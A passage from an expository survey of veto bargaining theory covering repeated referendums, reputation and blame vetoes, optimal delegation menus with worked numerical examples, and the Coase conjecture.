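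The protection weakens as the deadline moves further away. In the two-type example with a high type of probability 0.6, the proposer could refuse to deal until the last round and then offer 0.9. This plan is worth 0.54 to him with one round, 0.486 with two, 0.437 with three and 0.394 with four. The last figure is below the 0.40 that he could have immediately. He does better by making serious offers along the way, but his best plan in which offers never rise is still worth only about 0.471 with three rounds, compared with 0.511 with two. This decline requires delay to reduce his payoff. Otherwise, he could wait through any number of rounds and make his best single offer at the end.

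In an unpublished 1994 paper, Cameron and Elmes studied bargaining over many rounds, though still a fixed number, with a vetoer who looks ahead through all of them. According to Ali and colleagues, it was the only study before theirs of veto bargaining with hidden preferences that combined a long horizon with a forward-looking vetoer. Cameron and Elmes focused on skimming, a falling sequence of offers in which the highest remaining types accept first. Cameron cites the paper for the idea that each veto makes Congress revise its estimate of what the president will sign, and so offer more. Most models in the literature have only two rounds, so the proposer's commitment power comes partly from that assumption. Economists later studied bargaining with no last round, which raises different problems.

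### Referendums and voters who look ahead

Foresight is a strong assumption for a president and a stronger one for an electorate. Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 article, which started the work on repeated referendums, assumed that voters judge each proposal only against the status quo. Such naive voters are easier to exploit. If the vetoer in the uniform example were naive and delay did not reduce payoffs, the proposer could offer about 0.84 and then 0.37, for an expected gain of 0.353. Foresight reduces this gain to 0.317, which removes more than half of the benefit of a second vote.

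Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, compared naive voters with sophisticated ones, who anticipate the second proposal when they vote on the first. They studied both votes with the same voters and votes where the voters change. When voters are sophisticated, the proposer gains nothing from the second vote under some distributions of preferences, but does even better than with naive voters under others.

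One way this could happen is that the voters change and the first voter fears what the next one will accept. Suppose that in the uniform example a new voter with a newly drawn ideal point decides the second referendum. A first voter at 0.3 knows that after a veto the proposer will offer 2/3, which she likes less than the status quo and which passes with probability 1/3. To avoid that risk, she accepts offers up to about 0.62, whereas a naive voter at 0.3 accepts at most 0.6.

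Rosenthal and Zame also found that the proposer never does worse with two opportunities than with one, and that voters may gain as well. Their model has no discounting, as Evdokimov (2022) points out in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*. Discounting explains the fall from 0.54 to 0.511 in the example. Without it, the two-round plan would be worth 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.54, the same as the single offer. Rosenthal and Zame's result is therefore more plausible for a school board that returns to the voters a month later than for a legislature that may need a year to pass a new bill.

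With several voters, a vote has two effects. It decides whether the proposal passes if the others are exactly one vote short. If the proposal fails, the proposer learns from the count how much support he had, which affects his next offer. A voter who wants change may therefore vote no to make the electorate look more reluctant than it is. Morton wrote the first model of repeated referendums with strategic voters in 1988, but assumed that the first effect dominates. Chen has more recently studied the tension between the two, assuming that voters foresee the next proposal and vote yes on the first proposal if their ideal point is above some cutoff. Chen's 2022 paper compares a binding referendum with a straw poll followed by one binding vote. Votes in the straw poll matter only for the information they provide, since they can't pass anything.

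Evdokimov dropped the cutoff assumption. His voters look ahead, can discuss their votes, and know whether the state of the world is "high" or "low". Their ideal points are generally higher in the high state. The proposer does not know the state and can make two offers. If one yes vote is enough, the result is much like bargaining with a single vetoer, and there is only one equilibrium path. The proposer first makes a demanding offer that can pass only in the high state, then a more modest one if that fails.

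Evdokimov asked what remains of this when everyone is very patient. Ronald Coase had conjectured in 1972 that a seller who can always cut the price later cannot charge a high one now, because buyers will wait. A vetoer with a single-peaked preference may not want to wait, since the later offer can be too small for her. In the two-type example, the second offer of 0.4 falls short of the high type's ideal point of 0.45. Even if she barely minds waiting, she accepts 0.5 in the first round, since it is as far above 0.45 as 0.4 is below it. If the low type's ideal point were 0.3, the second offer would be 0.6, the high type would wait for it, and the proposer could get no more than about 0.6 in the first round. A second attempt is therefore more valuable to him when the possible vetoers have ideal points that are far apart.

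When two or more yes votes are needed, Evdokimov found a range of equilibrium payoffs, because the next proposal can depend on how many people voted yes. He also found that a stricter voting rule can increase the policy that passes. The proposer must then make a smaller second offer, which may be so small that voters who want substantial change would rather accept a large first one. He suggested that school budgets might be higher in New York, which holds a second vote, than in New Jersey, where a defeated budget led directly to a contingency plan, and higher in states that require 60 per cent approval. He did not test these theoretical predictions, which apply when other things are equal. From 2015 to 2019, New York voters rejected between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent of first budgets each year, but between 16.7 and 33.3 per cent of revised ones. Boards that have just lost a vote evidently still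 ask for too much fairly often, or misjudge their voters again.

A later version of this work, Evdokimov's *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024), removes the limit of two attempts and gives each voter only a private signal about the state. If at least two yes votes are needed and the signals are equally precise and nearly perfect, there is an equilibrium in which a patient proposer gets almost as much as if he knew the state. Voters can then pass a policy that some of them would prefer the group to reject, because a single no vote would not bring the better offer that a lone vetoer could hold out for.

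## Vetoes meant to impress others: reputation and blame (1997 to 2001)

In the models so far, a vetoer who rejects a bill she prefers to the status quo is holding out for a better version of it. Vetoes can also arise from two motives outside the bill. A president who will bargain with Congress again over other issues may want to look tough. And because voters are watching, Congress may want a veto more than a law.

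### A veto on one issue to gain on the next

McCarty (1997), in *Presidential Reputation and the Veto*, modelled a legislature and an executive who bargain over one issue after another. Cameron and McCarty later set out a version with two issues, each with its own status quo. The vetoer is either moderate or extreme. Only she knows which, and her ideal point is the same on both issues. Play runs as follows:

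1. The proposer makes one offer on the first issue. If she vetoes it, that issue stays at the status quo for good.
2. He revises his belief about her and makes one offer on the second issue, which she accepts or vetoes.

The second issue is the familiar one-offer game with two types, in which the moderate type gains if the proposer thinks she is extreme. She therefore has a reason to veto a first-issue bill that she likes but the extreme type would refuse, because signing it would reveal that she is moderate.

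This example uses the earlier ideal points of 0.2 and 0.4, with linear loss, two equally important issues and no discounting. The safe offer is 0.4, the bold offer is 0.8, and the extreme type has probability 0.4. If there were only one issue, the proposer would offer 0.8, for an expected payoff of 0.48.

With two issues, the proposer does better to open with 0.4 than with 0.8. If he opens with 0.8, the moderate type cannot always accept in equilibrium. As with a second offer on the same bill, a veto would then bring her a concession. She accepts only one time in three, which leaves him just willing to offer 0.8 again after a veto, and he gets 0.64 over both issues. If he opens with 0.4, both types accept, he learns nothing, and he offers 0.8 on the second issue, for a total of 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88.

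The proposer therefore concedes first and proposes tougher bills later, a pattern McCarty called a "honeymoon period". The moderate type gains 0.4 on the first issue without vetoing anything, because the proposer knows how she would respond to a tough first bill. Concessions come mostly early in a president's term and fade as fewer bills remain on which a reputation could help. Primo's suggestion that term limits hardly weaken the veto therefore depends on his assumption that the proposer knows the vetoer's preferences.

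The timing of vetoes is harder to predict. In this case no veto occurs on the first issue, and one occurs on the second with probability 0.4. But if the extreme type has probability 0.2, the proposer prefers a first offer of 0.8. The moderate type vetoes it with probability 1/4, so the first offer fails with probability 0.4, twice as often as it would without a second issue. A veto on the second issue then has probability 0.2. The proposer makes a mild first offer if the probability of the extreme type is between 1/4 and 1/2, and a bolder one if it is lower. A president is more likely to veto a given bill early in a term, but Congress may respond by writing milder bills.

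The honeymoon also requires real disagreement. If the proposer's ideal point were 0.4, a tough reputation would not help the vetoer, so Cameron and McCarty expected no honeymoon when one party controls both branches. The vetoer's preferences must be similar across issues too. Vetoing a farm bill builds no reputation on defence if preferences on the two issues are largely unrelated.

### A bill written to be vetoed

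In McCarty's model the proposer would rather avoid a veto, but in *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2000; journal version 2001) the proposer wants one. The players are Congress, which proposes a bill, the president, who can veto it, and the voters. Congress and the president know each other's preferences, so without the voters no veto would occur. Voters don't know whether the president is moderate or extreme, and they judge this from the bill and whether she signs it.

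The president and Congress both care about policy and about what voters conclude about the president. The president wants to look close to the voters, and Congress, run by the other party, wants her to look far from them. *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic* (McCarty 2002) works out a simple version with linear losses. As an illustration, suppose the extreme type is at 0.1, the moderate type at 0.4 and the voters at 0.5. Voters think the president is extreme with probability 0.25. The president puts a weight of 0.8 on policy and 0.2 on the voters' opinion, while Congress puts 0.4 on policy and 0.6 on their opinion.

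In equilibrium, Congress can send a bill at 0.875 whichever type of president it faces. The moderate president signs it and the extreme one vetoes it, so the voters learn her type from her decision.

| Voters' view of the president | Chance that she is extreme | Expected ideal point | Expected distance from voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bill | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| After she signs | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
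| After she vetoes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The moderate type signs although 0.875 is 0.075 further from her ideal point than the status quo is. She loses 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06 on policy by signing. A veto would make voters think her extreme and raise their distance by 0.3, so she would lose 0.2 × 0.3, also 0.06. So 0.875 is the highest bill she will sign. The extreme type would lose nine times as much on policy by signing as she would gain in reputation.

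Congress knows when it faces the extreme type and could offer her a compromise instead. The model assumes that voters treat an unexpected bill as a mistake and learn nothing from the bill itself. Both types would then sign any bill between 0 and about 0.256, leaving the voters' opinion unchanged. Such a compromise is worth at most 0.4 × 0.256 ≈ 0.103 to Congress. The veto raises the voters' distance from the president from 0.175 to 0.4, which is worth 0.6 × 0.225 = 0.135. Congress therefore prefers the veto, even though both sides would prefer a law at 0.15 to the status quo.

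Let *e* and *m* be the two ideal points, π the probability of the extreme type, *w* the weight Congress puts on policy and *u* the weight the president puts on it. If Congress's own ideal point is far enough away, as it is here, McCarty's two conditions for this equilibrium are:

- (1/*w* − 1/*u*) × (1 − π) × (*m* − *e*) > 2*e*
- (1/*w* − 1/*u*) × π < 2

The first condition compares the damage to the president's image with the compromise that Congress gives up. Here the left side is 0.281 and the right side is 0.2. The second ensures that Congress sends the tough bill to a moderate president too. If Congress cared about little besides blame, it would rather send her a mild bill that either type would sign, because signing a tough one would improve her image. A veto would then no longer separate the two types.

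Several predictions follow:

- Voters must be unsure of the president's views, since a veto tells them nothing if they already know her type.
- The best target is a president whom voters think moderate. In the example the tactic stops paying once they think she is extreme with probability above about 0.47.
- The president must care more about the policy than Congress does, or Congress would rather have the law.
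- Vetoes of this kind require divided government. A Congress that gains from a popular president has no use for them.
- They should be more common in election years, when both sides put less weight on policy. This prediction assumes that the second condition continues to hold.

McCarty used the last point to explain why early presidents seldom vetoed bills. In his view, a blame veto became worthwhile only when ordinary voters, rather than political elites, chose the president.

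The voters in this model are not fooled. Averaged over the two types, their distance from the president after the bill is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.175, the same as before. Congress gains when the president is extreme and loses when she is moderate. But the voters get worse policy. If nobody had been watching, Congress would have offered 0.2 to the extreme type and 0.8 to the moderate one. Both are nearer to the voters' ideal point than the actual outcomes, which are 0 and 0.875 respectively. In return, the voters learn the president's type before the next election.

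### How these delays differ from haggling

In the bargaining that Ali and colleagues describe, delay separates vetoer types only within a single issue. The proposer also learns from a reputation veto, but the vetoer gives up a law on one issue to get a better one on another. The proposer learns nothing new from a blame veto, so he has no reason to soften the bill afterwards, and the delay lasts until the audience has acted, usually in an election.

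Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, gave the Family and Medical Leave Act as a clear case. A Democratic Congress sent it to President George H. W. Bush just before the 1992 election. He had publicly opposed it and Congress lacked the votes to override him, so telling Congress more about his preferences would have changed nothing. The Democrats campaigned on the vetoed bill, won the presidency and enacted family leave in 1993.

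The two vetoes of December 2025 look different. They surprised the bills' sponsors, and the president's own party controlled Congress, so the bills were probably not meant to embarrass him. Cameron and McCarty noted that vetoes should come as a surprise when Congress is unsure of the president's preferences, whereas in the blame model everyone, even the voters, may expect the veto.

### Objections and other audiences

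Cameron and Gibson doubted that blame explains most vetoes. By Cameron's strict criteria, few vetoes in the twentieth century were about blame. They also asked why a party would repeatedly pass much the same doomed bill, as House Republicans did when they voted 54 times in four years to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. If one veto shows voters where the president stands, further attempts tell them nothing new. Cameron and Gibson answered that the party is sending a message about itself, because it wants its own most committed supporters to believe in it.

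In *Virtue Signaling*, Gibbs and Cameron (2020) model a legislator who is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about staying in office. Constituents want the status quo changed, but for now a veto player blocks any change. Each doomed attempt takes the legislator time. Constituents notice the attempts with some probability and then decide whether to re-elect the legislator.

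A slacker would copy the zealot as long as the extra chance of re-election was worth more than the effort. The zealot therefore has to make enough attempts to deter the slacker. If holding office is worth ten times the effort of one attempt, and constituents notice with probability 0.8, that takes eight attempts. The zealot is willing to make that many because re-election also brings a chance to change the policy later. This explains why attempts are repeated, which the blame model doesn't. The result holds most firmly when constituents think a challenger is more likely to be a zealot than the incumbent is. If they trust the incumbent, there is also an equilibrium with no doomed bills.

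Vetoers may also reject a bill to impress an audience. In *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020), centrist members of Congress reject a bill that would benefit them because a strong outside actor to their right, such as a donor or an activist group, is watching. *The Reputation Politics* (Gibbs, 2023) applies the idea to the filibuster, by which a minority in the Senate holds up a bill. Obstruction uses up scarce time, so it shows that a party really cares about an issue. LSE's *Senators use obstructions like the filibuster to signal policy priorities* (2024) adds that a majority may introduce a bill only to find out whether a threatened filibuster is a bluff. Gibbs also found that a party may give up a victory to deny its rival the chance to signal.

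Scholars still disagree about which audience rewards politicians for provoking vetoes. *Rewarding Dysfunction*, a study of interest groups and deliberate legislative failure, notes that the blame model assumes an audience of moderate or undecided voters, while other accounts assume one of partisans. It concludes that neither theory nor evidence has settled the question. The answer matters because a bill that makes a president look extreme to moderates isn't necessarily the one that excites activists.

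Cameron and McCarty also discussed a model by Eric Magar in which politicians simply enjoy taking a position. The model can explain a veto that Congress is certain to override, but Cameron and McCarty objected that it gives voters no clear reason to reward politicians for taking a position.

### Would better-informed voters end the tactic?

The effect of better-informed voters depends on what they know more about. If voters knew the president's ideal point, the blame veto would disappear, because it could no longer change their minds. But if they know more about what happens in Congress, doomed bills can become more common. In Gibbs and Cameron's model, when the chance that constituents notice rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the zealot's doomed attempts double from four to eight. Gibbs and Cameron suggested that cable news and social media may have made such bills more common. The extra bills help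 constituents learn whom to keep in office, although they may take time from preparing a law that could pass.

Exposing Congress's motive doesn't help in the blame model either. Voters in the model already understand that Congress wants the president to look bad, and they still learn her type from the veto. One limit of the model that Cameron and McCarty listed is that its voters have nothing to learn about Congress. Real voters may hold it against Congress when it provokes a veto. In the survey experiment reported in *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide*, people who learned that Congress had provoked a veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure, and so were people who knew more about politics. If that reaction is strong enough, Congress no longer gains from provoking a veto.

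Partisanship probably weakens the effect. *Media Coverage of the Senate Filibuster and Its Effects on Public Opinion* found limited evidence that fuller reporting changes minds. Where it did, supporters of the minority party turned against the policy, and supporters of the majority turned against the procedure. Voters may also lack the most important information. In *Partisan Traps*, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda (2023) modelled incumbents who pass up reforms that would benefit everyone, so that voters conclude such reforms are rarely possible and vote on ideology alone. More news about actual fights would not tell voters about reforms that nobody proposed.

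Changing politicians' incentives may work better than informing voters. In the blame model, vetoes disappear when Congress gains from the president's popularity. Buisseret, in a Warwick working paper on elections, similarly found that voters can be better off when they do not vote separately on the proposer and the veto player.

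## Offering a menu instead of a single proposal (2021)

In the uniform example, the proposer's expected gain rises from 0.296 with a single offer to 0.317 with two. Kartik and colleagues looked for the highest expected gain he could get under any procedure, with any number of rounds of talk and offers, if he could not pay the vetoer for her consent. They assumed that he had full commitment and that both sides cared only about the policy, not about an audience. His expected gain under the best such procedure is called his commitment payoff.

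### From procedures to menus

Nobody could check every possible procedure one by one, but a standard argument called the revelation principle makes this unnecessary. Take any procedure and the way the vetoer behaves in it. Each type of vetoer ends up with some policy. Now replace the procedure with a simple rule: the vetoer reports her ideal point v, and the rule gives her the policy that this type would have reached. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would only bring her what another type gets, and she could already have had that by acting like the other type in the original procedure. The search therefore covers only rules that attach a policy to each report and satisfy two conditions:

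- Incentive condition: no type prefers another type's policy to her own.
- Participation condition: no type prefers the status quo to her own policy.

Suppose the rule involves no randomness. The proposer could then list every policy the rule can select and let the vetoer pick one or veto them all. By the two conditions, she would pick the policy that the rule gives her type. Choosing such a rule is therefore equivalent to choosing a menu, which economists also call a delegation set because the proposer delegates the final choice to the vetoer.

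In the uniform example, each of the earlier procedures leads to the same outcomes as a menu. A single offer corresponds to the menu {2/3}, Matthews's veto threats to {0.586, 1}, and two offers without discounting to {0.521, 0.805}.

The proposer can always include his ideal point, 1, because any type who switches to it makes him better off. He also loses nothing by leaving out policies below 0 or above 1. The difficult choice is which policies between 0 and 1 to include. A compromise at 0.5 wins over some types who would otherwise veto, but it also attracts types who would have accepted a policy closer to 1.

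### Offering every policy up to the proposer's ideal point

In the uniform example, the proposer should offer every policy from 0 to 1. His best single offer is 2/3. If he adds every policy from there up to 1, types above 2/3 choose something higher and nobody chooses anything lower, so his expected gain rises from 0.296 to 0.309. With a menu from c to 1, his expected gain is 1/3 − c³/12, so lowering the minimum to 0 raises it further, to 1/3.

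Kartik and colleagues call this menu full delegation. They proved that it is optimal for any risk-averse or risk-neutral proposer, provided that the density of v never rises between 0 and 1. Suppose the proposer removes the policies between 0.4 and 0.8 from the full menu. Types between 0.4 and 0.6 then choose 0.4, and types between 0.6 and 0.8 choose 0.8. If the density is flat, the two groups are equally large and the average policy stays at 0.6, but the outcome is riskier. With quadratic loss, the proposer's average gain from these types falls from 0.827 to 0.8. If the density is falling, more types move down than up, so the average policy falls too. Any smaller menu is the full menu with some gaps, and no gap helps him.

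The density can rise a little if the proposer is risk-averse. With quadratic loss, the exact condition is that (1 − v) × f′(v) is at most 2f(v) for every v between 0 and 1. With linear loss, the density must not rise. Full delegation also requires that some types want no change. If the lowest possible type were 0.2, every type would accept 0.4, so the proposer would have no reason to include anything smaller in the menu.

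| Procedure in the uniform example | Proposer's expected gain | Vetoer's average gain | Chance that the status quo stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.667 |
| Vetoer speaks first, one offer | 0.311 | 0.155 | 0.646 |
| Two offers, no cost of waiting | 0.317 | 0.159 | 0.630 |
| Menu of every policy from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Proposer knows v | 0.417 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

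The menu removes every avoidable veto and gives the proposer four fifths of what he would gain if he knew v. But every vetoer with v between 0 and 1 gets her favorite policy, even though only the proposer can make proposals and he can commit to any procedure. No type wants to prove her preferences to him, whereas types above 5/6 did when he made a single offer.

### Offering only the proposer's ideal point

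The opposite result holds for a proposer with linear loss who thinks higher ideal points are more likely than lower ones. Cutting a gap into the menu now moves more types up than down, and he doesn't mind the extra risk, so he keeps cutting until only his ideal point is left. Kartik and colleagues call this "no compromise". Under linear loss, it is optimal exactly when the average density over any stretch running up from 1/2 is at least as high as over any stretch running down from 1/2, so the density need not rise everywhere.

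A proposer with quadratic loss never offers only 1. If he adds 0.99 to the menu, he loses almost nothing with the types who switch to it, and he reaches agreement with types between 0.495 and 0.5, who would have vetoed 1.

### A menu with a minimum

A menu of every policy from some threshold c up to 1, called interval delegation, lies between these extremes. Kartik and colleagues proved that such a menu is optimal if the density of v is log-concave between 0 and 1 and the proposer has linear loss, quadratic loss or a weighted mix of the two. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upwards, which rules out two separate peaks. Normal and uniform distributions are log-concave.

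Under linear loss, the threshold comes from comparing two small effects that arise when the proposer raises c slightly. Types below c/2 veto, types between c/2 and c take c, and types above c take their own ideal point.

1. Types between c/2 and c still accept and now give him a little more. Their probability is F(c) − F(c/2).
2. As with a single offer, he loses the types who were only just willing to accept. Here they are at c/2, and the loss is (c/2) × f(c/2).
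3. Types above c pay no attention to the change.

The best threshold balances the gain and the loss:

F(c) − F(c/2) = (c/2) × f(c/2)

For a single offer a, the same reasoning gives 1 − F(a/2) = (a/2) × f(a/2). The left side is larger than with a menu because a higher offer brings the proposer more from every type who accepts, including the keenest. With a menu, the keenest types choose high policies anyway, so he gains less by raising the minimum and sets it lower than the single offer.

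The peaked example shows the difference. Here v lies between 0 and 1, and its density rises from 0.1 at 0 to 1.9 at 1/2, then falls back symmetrically. The proposer has linear loss. For c between 1/2 and 1,

- F(c) = 1 − 0.1(1 − c) − 1.8(1 − c)²
- F(c/2) = 0.05c + 0.45c²
- (c/2) × f(c/2) = 0.05c + 0.9c²

and the threshold condition reduces to 7c² − 8c + 2 = 0. The solution in that range is c = (4 + √2)/7, or about 0.773. No threshold below 1/2 is optimal, because there the gain from raising c always exceeds the loss.

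| Menu in the peaked example | Proposer's expected gain | Vetoer's average gain (quadratic loss) | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.500 |
| Best single offer, 0.824 | 0.538 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Veto threats: 0.814 or 1 | 0.543 | 0.231 | 0.339 |
| Every policy from 0.773 to 1 | 0.545 | 0.242 | 0.308 |
| Every policy from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.296 | 0 |

Nearly a third of types still veto the best menu, although all of them want some change. A vetoer at 0.3 would accept anything up to 0.6, but the proposer leaves those policies off the menu because too many higher types would choose them. If the proposer knew v, he would gain 0.825 on average.

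In this example, no type of vetoer is worse off when the proposer replaces his single offer with the best menu, and many are better off. Kartik and colleagues showed that this comparison and the one with veto threats hold quite generally when interval delegation is optimal and the threshold condition has a single solution.

The best menu sometimes leaves out intermediate policies. Suppose the proposer has linear loss and thinks the vetoer probably wants either very little change or a great deal, so that the density of the vetoer's ideal point falls and then rises. The proposer's best menu then consists of the policies from 0 up to some modest limit, together with his own ideal point.

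### Risk, alignment and discretion

A more risk-averse proposer offers a wider menu, because a veto is his worst outcome. If the proposer in the peaked example had quadratic loss, the threshold would fall from 0.773 to 0.472 and the chance of a veto from 0.308 to 0.124. If he were risk-averse enough, he would offer everything from 0 to 1.

More surprisingly, the proposer gives the vetoer less choice when she is more likely to share his wishes. With linear loss, he offers every policy if the density of her ideal point decreases over the interval [0, 1], and only his own ideal point if it increases. If the density is constant, all thresholds are equally good for him.

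The usual rule in the study of delegation is the opposite. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, Bengt Holmström showed in his founding work of 1978 and 1984 that an agent gets more discretion the more closely her preferences match the principal's. Holmström's principal wants different actions in different circumstances, so he wants to use what the agent knows and limits her choice only because she is biased. The proposer in veto bargaining wants 1 whatever v is, so the vetoer's information helps him only to predict what she will accept. He gives her a choice only to win her consent, and he need not do so if she is likely to consent anyway.

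The result requires a fairly strong definition of "more likely to agree", under which the higher of any two ideal points between 0 and 1 must become relatively more likely. Kartik and colleagues noted that under some weaker definitions, the proposer may offer a wider menu to a vetoer who is more likely to agree.

Raising the status quo can also, unexpectedly, lower the proposer's minimum offer. In the peaked example, if the status quo moves from 0 to 0.6, his minimum drops from 0.773 to 0.6. He now offers everything above 0.6 because the density falls from there to 1. The effect is clearer in Holmström's setting. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) shows that if the principal always wants somewhat more than the agent and the density is log-concave, better outside options for the agent always widen the best menu.

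### Menus and the control of information

Choosing a menu is mathematically the same as solving a persuasion problem, in which a sender decides in advance how much to reveal about an unknown number and a receiver acts on her best estimate of it. The link is easiest to see for a proposer with linear loss, whose expected gain is the expected policy.

1. The expected policy equals the probability that the final policy exceeds x, averaged over all x from 0 to 1.
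2. If the menu contains x, the final policy exceeds x when v does, which has probability 1 − F(x).
3. If x falls in a gap in the menu, the final policy exceeds x when the vetoer chooses the upper edge of the gap. She does so when v is above the midpoint m, which has probability 1 − F(m).

The variable x can be treated as the unknown number in a persuasion problem, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Including x in the menu corresponds to revealing it. Leaving a gap corresponds to telling the receiver only that x lies in the gap, so her best estimate is the midpoint. The sender's payoff is 1 minus F of her estimate. In the peaked example, he would reveal x if it is above 0.773 and otherwise reveal only that it is below.

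Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, proved the equivalence for a much wider class of preferences, including cases in which the agent can walk away. They used it to study a regulator who limits the prices of a monopolist with unknown costs. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator should set a price cap, which should be higher if the monopolist can shut down instead of selling at a loss. The published version, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025), extended the equivalence to random rules.

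The equivalence lets economists solve one problem with the tools of the other, but the two methods don't necessarily give a proposer the same result with the same vetoer. In the model of Kim and colleagues, a proposer who optimally chooses what the vetoer learns about her own interests gains nothing by also offering a menu.

### Lotteries over policies

A procedure may also leave the result partly to chance. Delay has the same effect in these models, because a discounted gain next round is worth the same as a chance of that gain now. A search over all procedures must therefore include menus of lotteries.

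A lottery can help because it attracts fewer types than a sure compromise does. Suppose that the proposer has linear loss and that the density of v rises everywhere except between 0.45 and 0.55, where it falls slightly. He would like to offer a compromise to the types in that band alone. But if he adds 0.5 to the menu, he attracts every type between 0.25 and 0.75, and he does better offering only his ideal point. He can instead add a lottery that yields policy 0.1 with probability 5/9 and policy 1 with probability 4/9. Its average is also 0.5, but the risk makes it less attractive to the vetoer than a sure 0.5. With quadratic loss, a vetoer of type v gains v − 0.45 from the lottery, 2v − 1 from the proposer's ideal point and nothing from a veto, so she chooses the lottery only if v is between 0.45 and 0.55.

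Types in the lower half of the band would otherwise have vetoed, so he gains 0.5 on average with each of them. He loses the same amount with each type in the upper half, who would have taken 1. Because the density is falling, the type is slightly more likely to be in the lower half, so he gains overall.

Such cases are fairly special. The conditions given above for the three kinds of menu ensure that no lottery can improve on those menus. Kartik and colleagues also suggested that a president's choice of judges for the Senate to confirm can act as a lottery in practice. A nominee with a thin record is a gamble for both sides, while one with a long record of published opinions is close to a known policy.

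### Prosecutors and legislatures

American juries can often convict a defendant of a less serious crime than the one charged, such as manslaughter instead of murder. Kartik and colleagues treated this doctrine of "lesser-included offences" as a menu. The prosecutor is the proposer and wants the heaviest penalty, the jury is the vetoer, and acquittal is the status quo. The jury's type is the penalty it thinks is right.

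The doctrine only forces a prosecutor to offer a full menu, so he cannot gain from it if he can already choose exactly which charges the jury considers. He loses nothing if he would have offered a full menu anyway, for instance because he strongly dislikes the risk of an acquittal. If he could otherwise bring only one charge, the doctrine may help him. It raises his expected gain from 0.296 to 0.333 in the uniform example, but cuts it from 0.538 to 0.5 in the peaked example. So a rule that seems to protect defendants can hurt them on average, depending on what juries are likely to think. In the model, a jury without a suitable charge picks the nearest one. The Supreme Court worried about the same behaviour in *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), warning that a jury without a middle option might convict too readily.

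A bill that authorises spending up to some limit lets an executive who controls the agency choose any lower amount. The theory predicts that Congress will leave more discretion to a president who disagrees with it, whereas political scientists usually expect Congress to leave more to an ally. Kartik and colleagues gave the Iraq war as an example. In 2007 Congress passed a funding bill that set an April 2008 deadline for American troops to withdraw. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and the Democrats could not override him. The bill that became law replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress, which left him more discretion. The case fits the theory only loosely, since the two-round models also predict a concession after a veto.

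Testing the prediction more widely would be hard. Congress may also leave decisions to the president because the executive branch knows more, which would have the opposite effect. A president may choose before any bill passes, by telling Congress which of several versions to send, and the final law would then show no discretion.

### Why menus seem rare

Many proposers nevertheless offer a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. In 2025, for example, the University of Florida's trustees sent the state board one candidate for president. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei (2022) note that the House of Representatives often votes on bills under a "closed rule", which allows only approval or rejection, and that company boards can usually reject a proposal but not enact their own.

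The best menu gives the proposer the most that any procedure could achieve, so the result matters even if nobody writes a menu. Veto threats bring the proposer within 0.002 of that maximum in the peaked example. Ali and colleagues later showed that a patient proposer who makes one offer at a time can sometimes reach it. Menus can also take less obvious forms, such as spending limits or consultation before a vote.

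Another reason may be that a menu is sometimes hardly worth the trouble. It raises the proposer's expected gain over a single offer by 12.5 per cent in the uniform example, but by only about 1 per cent in the peaked one. The effort of drafting several complete bills or finding several good candidates could easily outweigh an increase that small.

Single proposals also make sense when the proposer has the private information, as in Hu and Lei's model. Suppose an adviser knows whether a mild or an aggressive policy suits the circumstances, and the two cases are equally likely. He makes one proposal, which a decision-maker can veto. Whatever the circumstances, the aggressive policy is worth 2 to him, the mild one 1 and the status quo nothing. The decision-maker gains 1 from a suitable policy and loses 3 from an unsuitable one. If she commits in advance to approve every mild proposal but only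 half of the aggressive ones, the adviser expects 1 from either and has no reason to lie. She then gains 3/4 on average, whereas without his information she could do no better than keep the status quo.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, propose a procedure that they call quite natural. One party offers a set of policies, and the other either picks from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose. The procedure has a different purpose, however. It leads two parties who know each other's preferences to a fair compromise, and neither holds a lasting veto.

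The assumption of commitment is harder to defend. It is harmless in the uniform example, because a vetoer who rejects the full menu wants nothing the proposer would offer next. In the peaked example, the proposer learns from a veto of the menu from 0.773 to 1 that v is below 0.387. Every remaining type wants some change, and his best single offer to them would be about 0.442. A vetoer at 0.5 gains 0.175 if she takes 0.773 from the menu, but would gain 0.247 from 0.442. Unless delay hurts her or the proposer can convince her that no further offer will come, she will veto the menu and wait.

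## Offers without a last round: why the proposer may have to give way

Without a known deadline, the proposer can offer something milder after every veto, and the vetoer knows this. Economists first studied the problem with a seller in place of the proposer.

### A seller who can always cut the price

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, first stated the conjecture that Evdokimov applied to votes. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides, illustrates the problem with the example of the American government selling federal land. The government would like to charge only the monopoly price. But once the buyers willing to pay most have bought, it gains by repeatedly cutting the price for the rest. Buyers who foresee the cuts wait for them, so if the government can change the price quickly, it has to start close to the competitive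 price.

Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, give an example in which half the buyers value a good at 3 and half at 1. The good costs the seller nothing, and a gain in the next round is worth half as much as a gain now. If the seller could commit to a price, he would always charge 3 and earn 1.5 per buyer on average. Without commitment, he would cut the price to 1 as soon as only the low buyers remained. A high buyer who waits for that price gains 2 a round later, which is worth 1 to her today, so she refuses to pay more than 2. The seller therefore charges 2 and then 1, and earns 1.25 per buyer on average.

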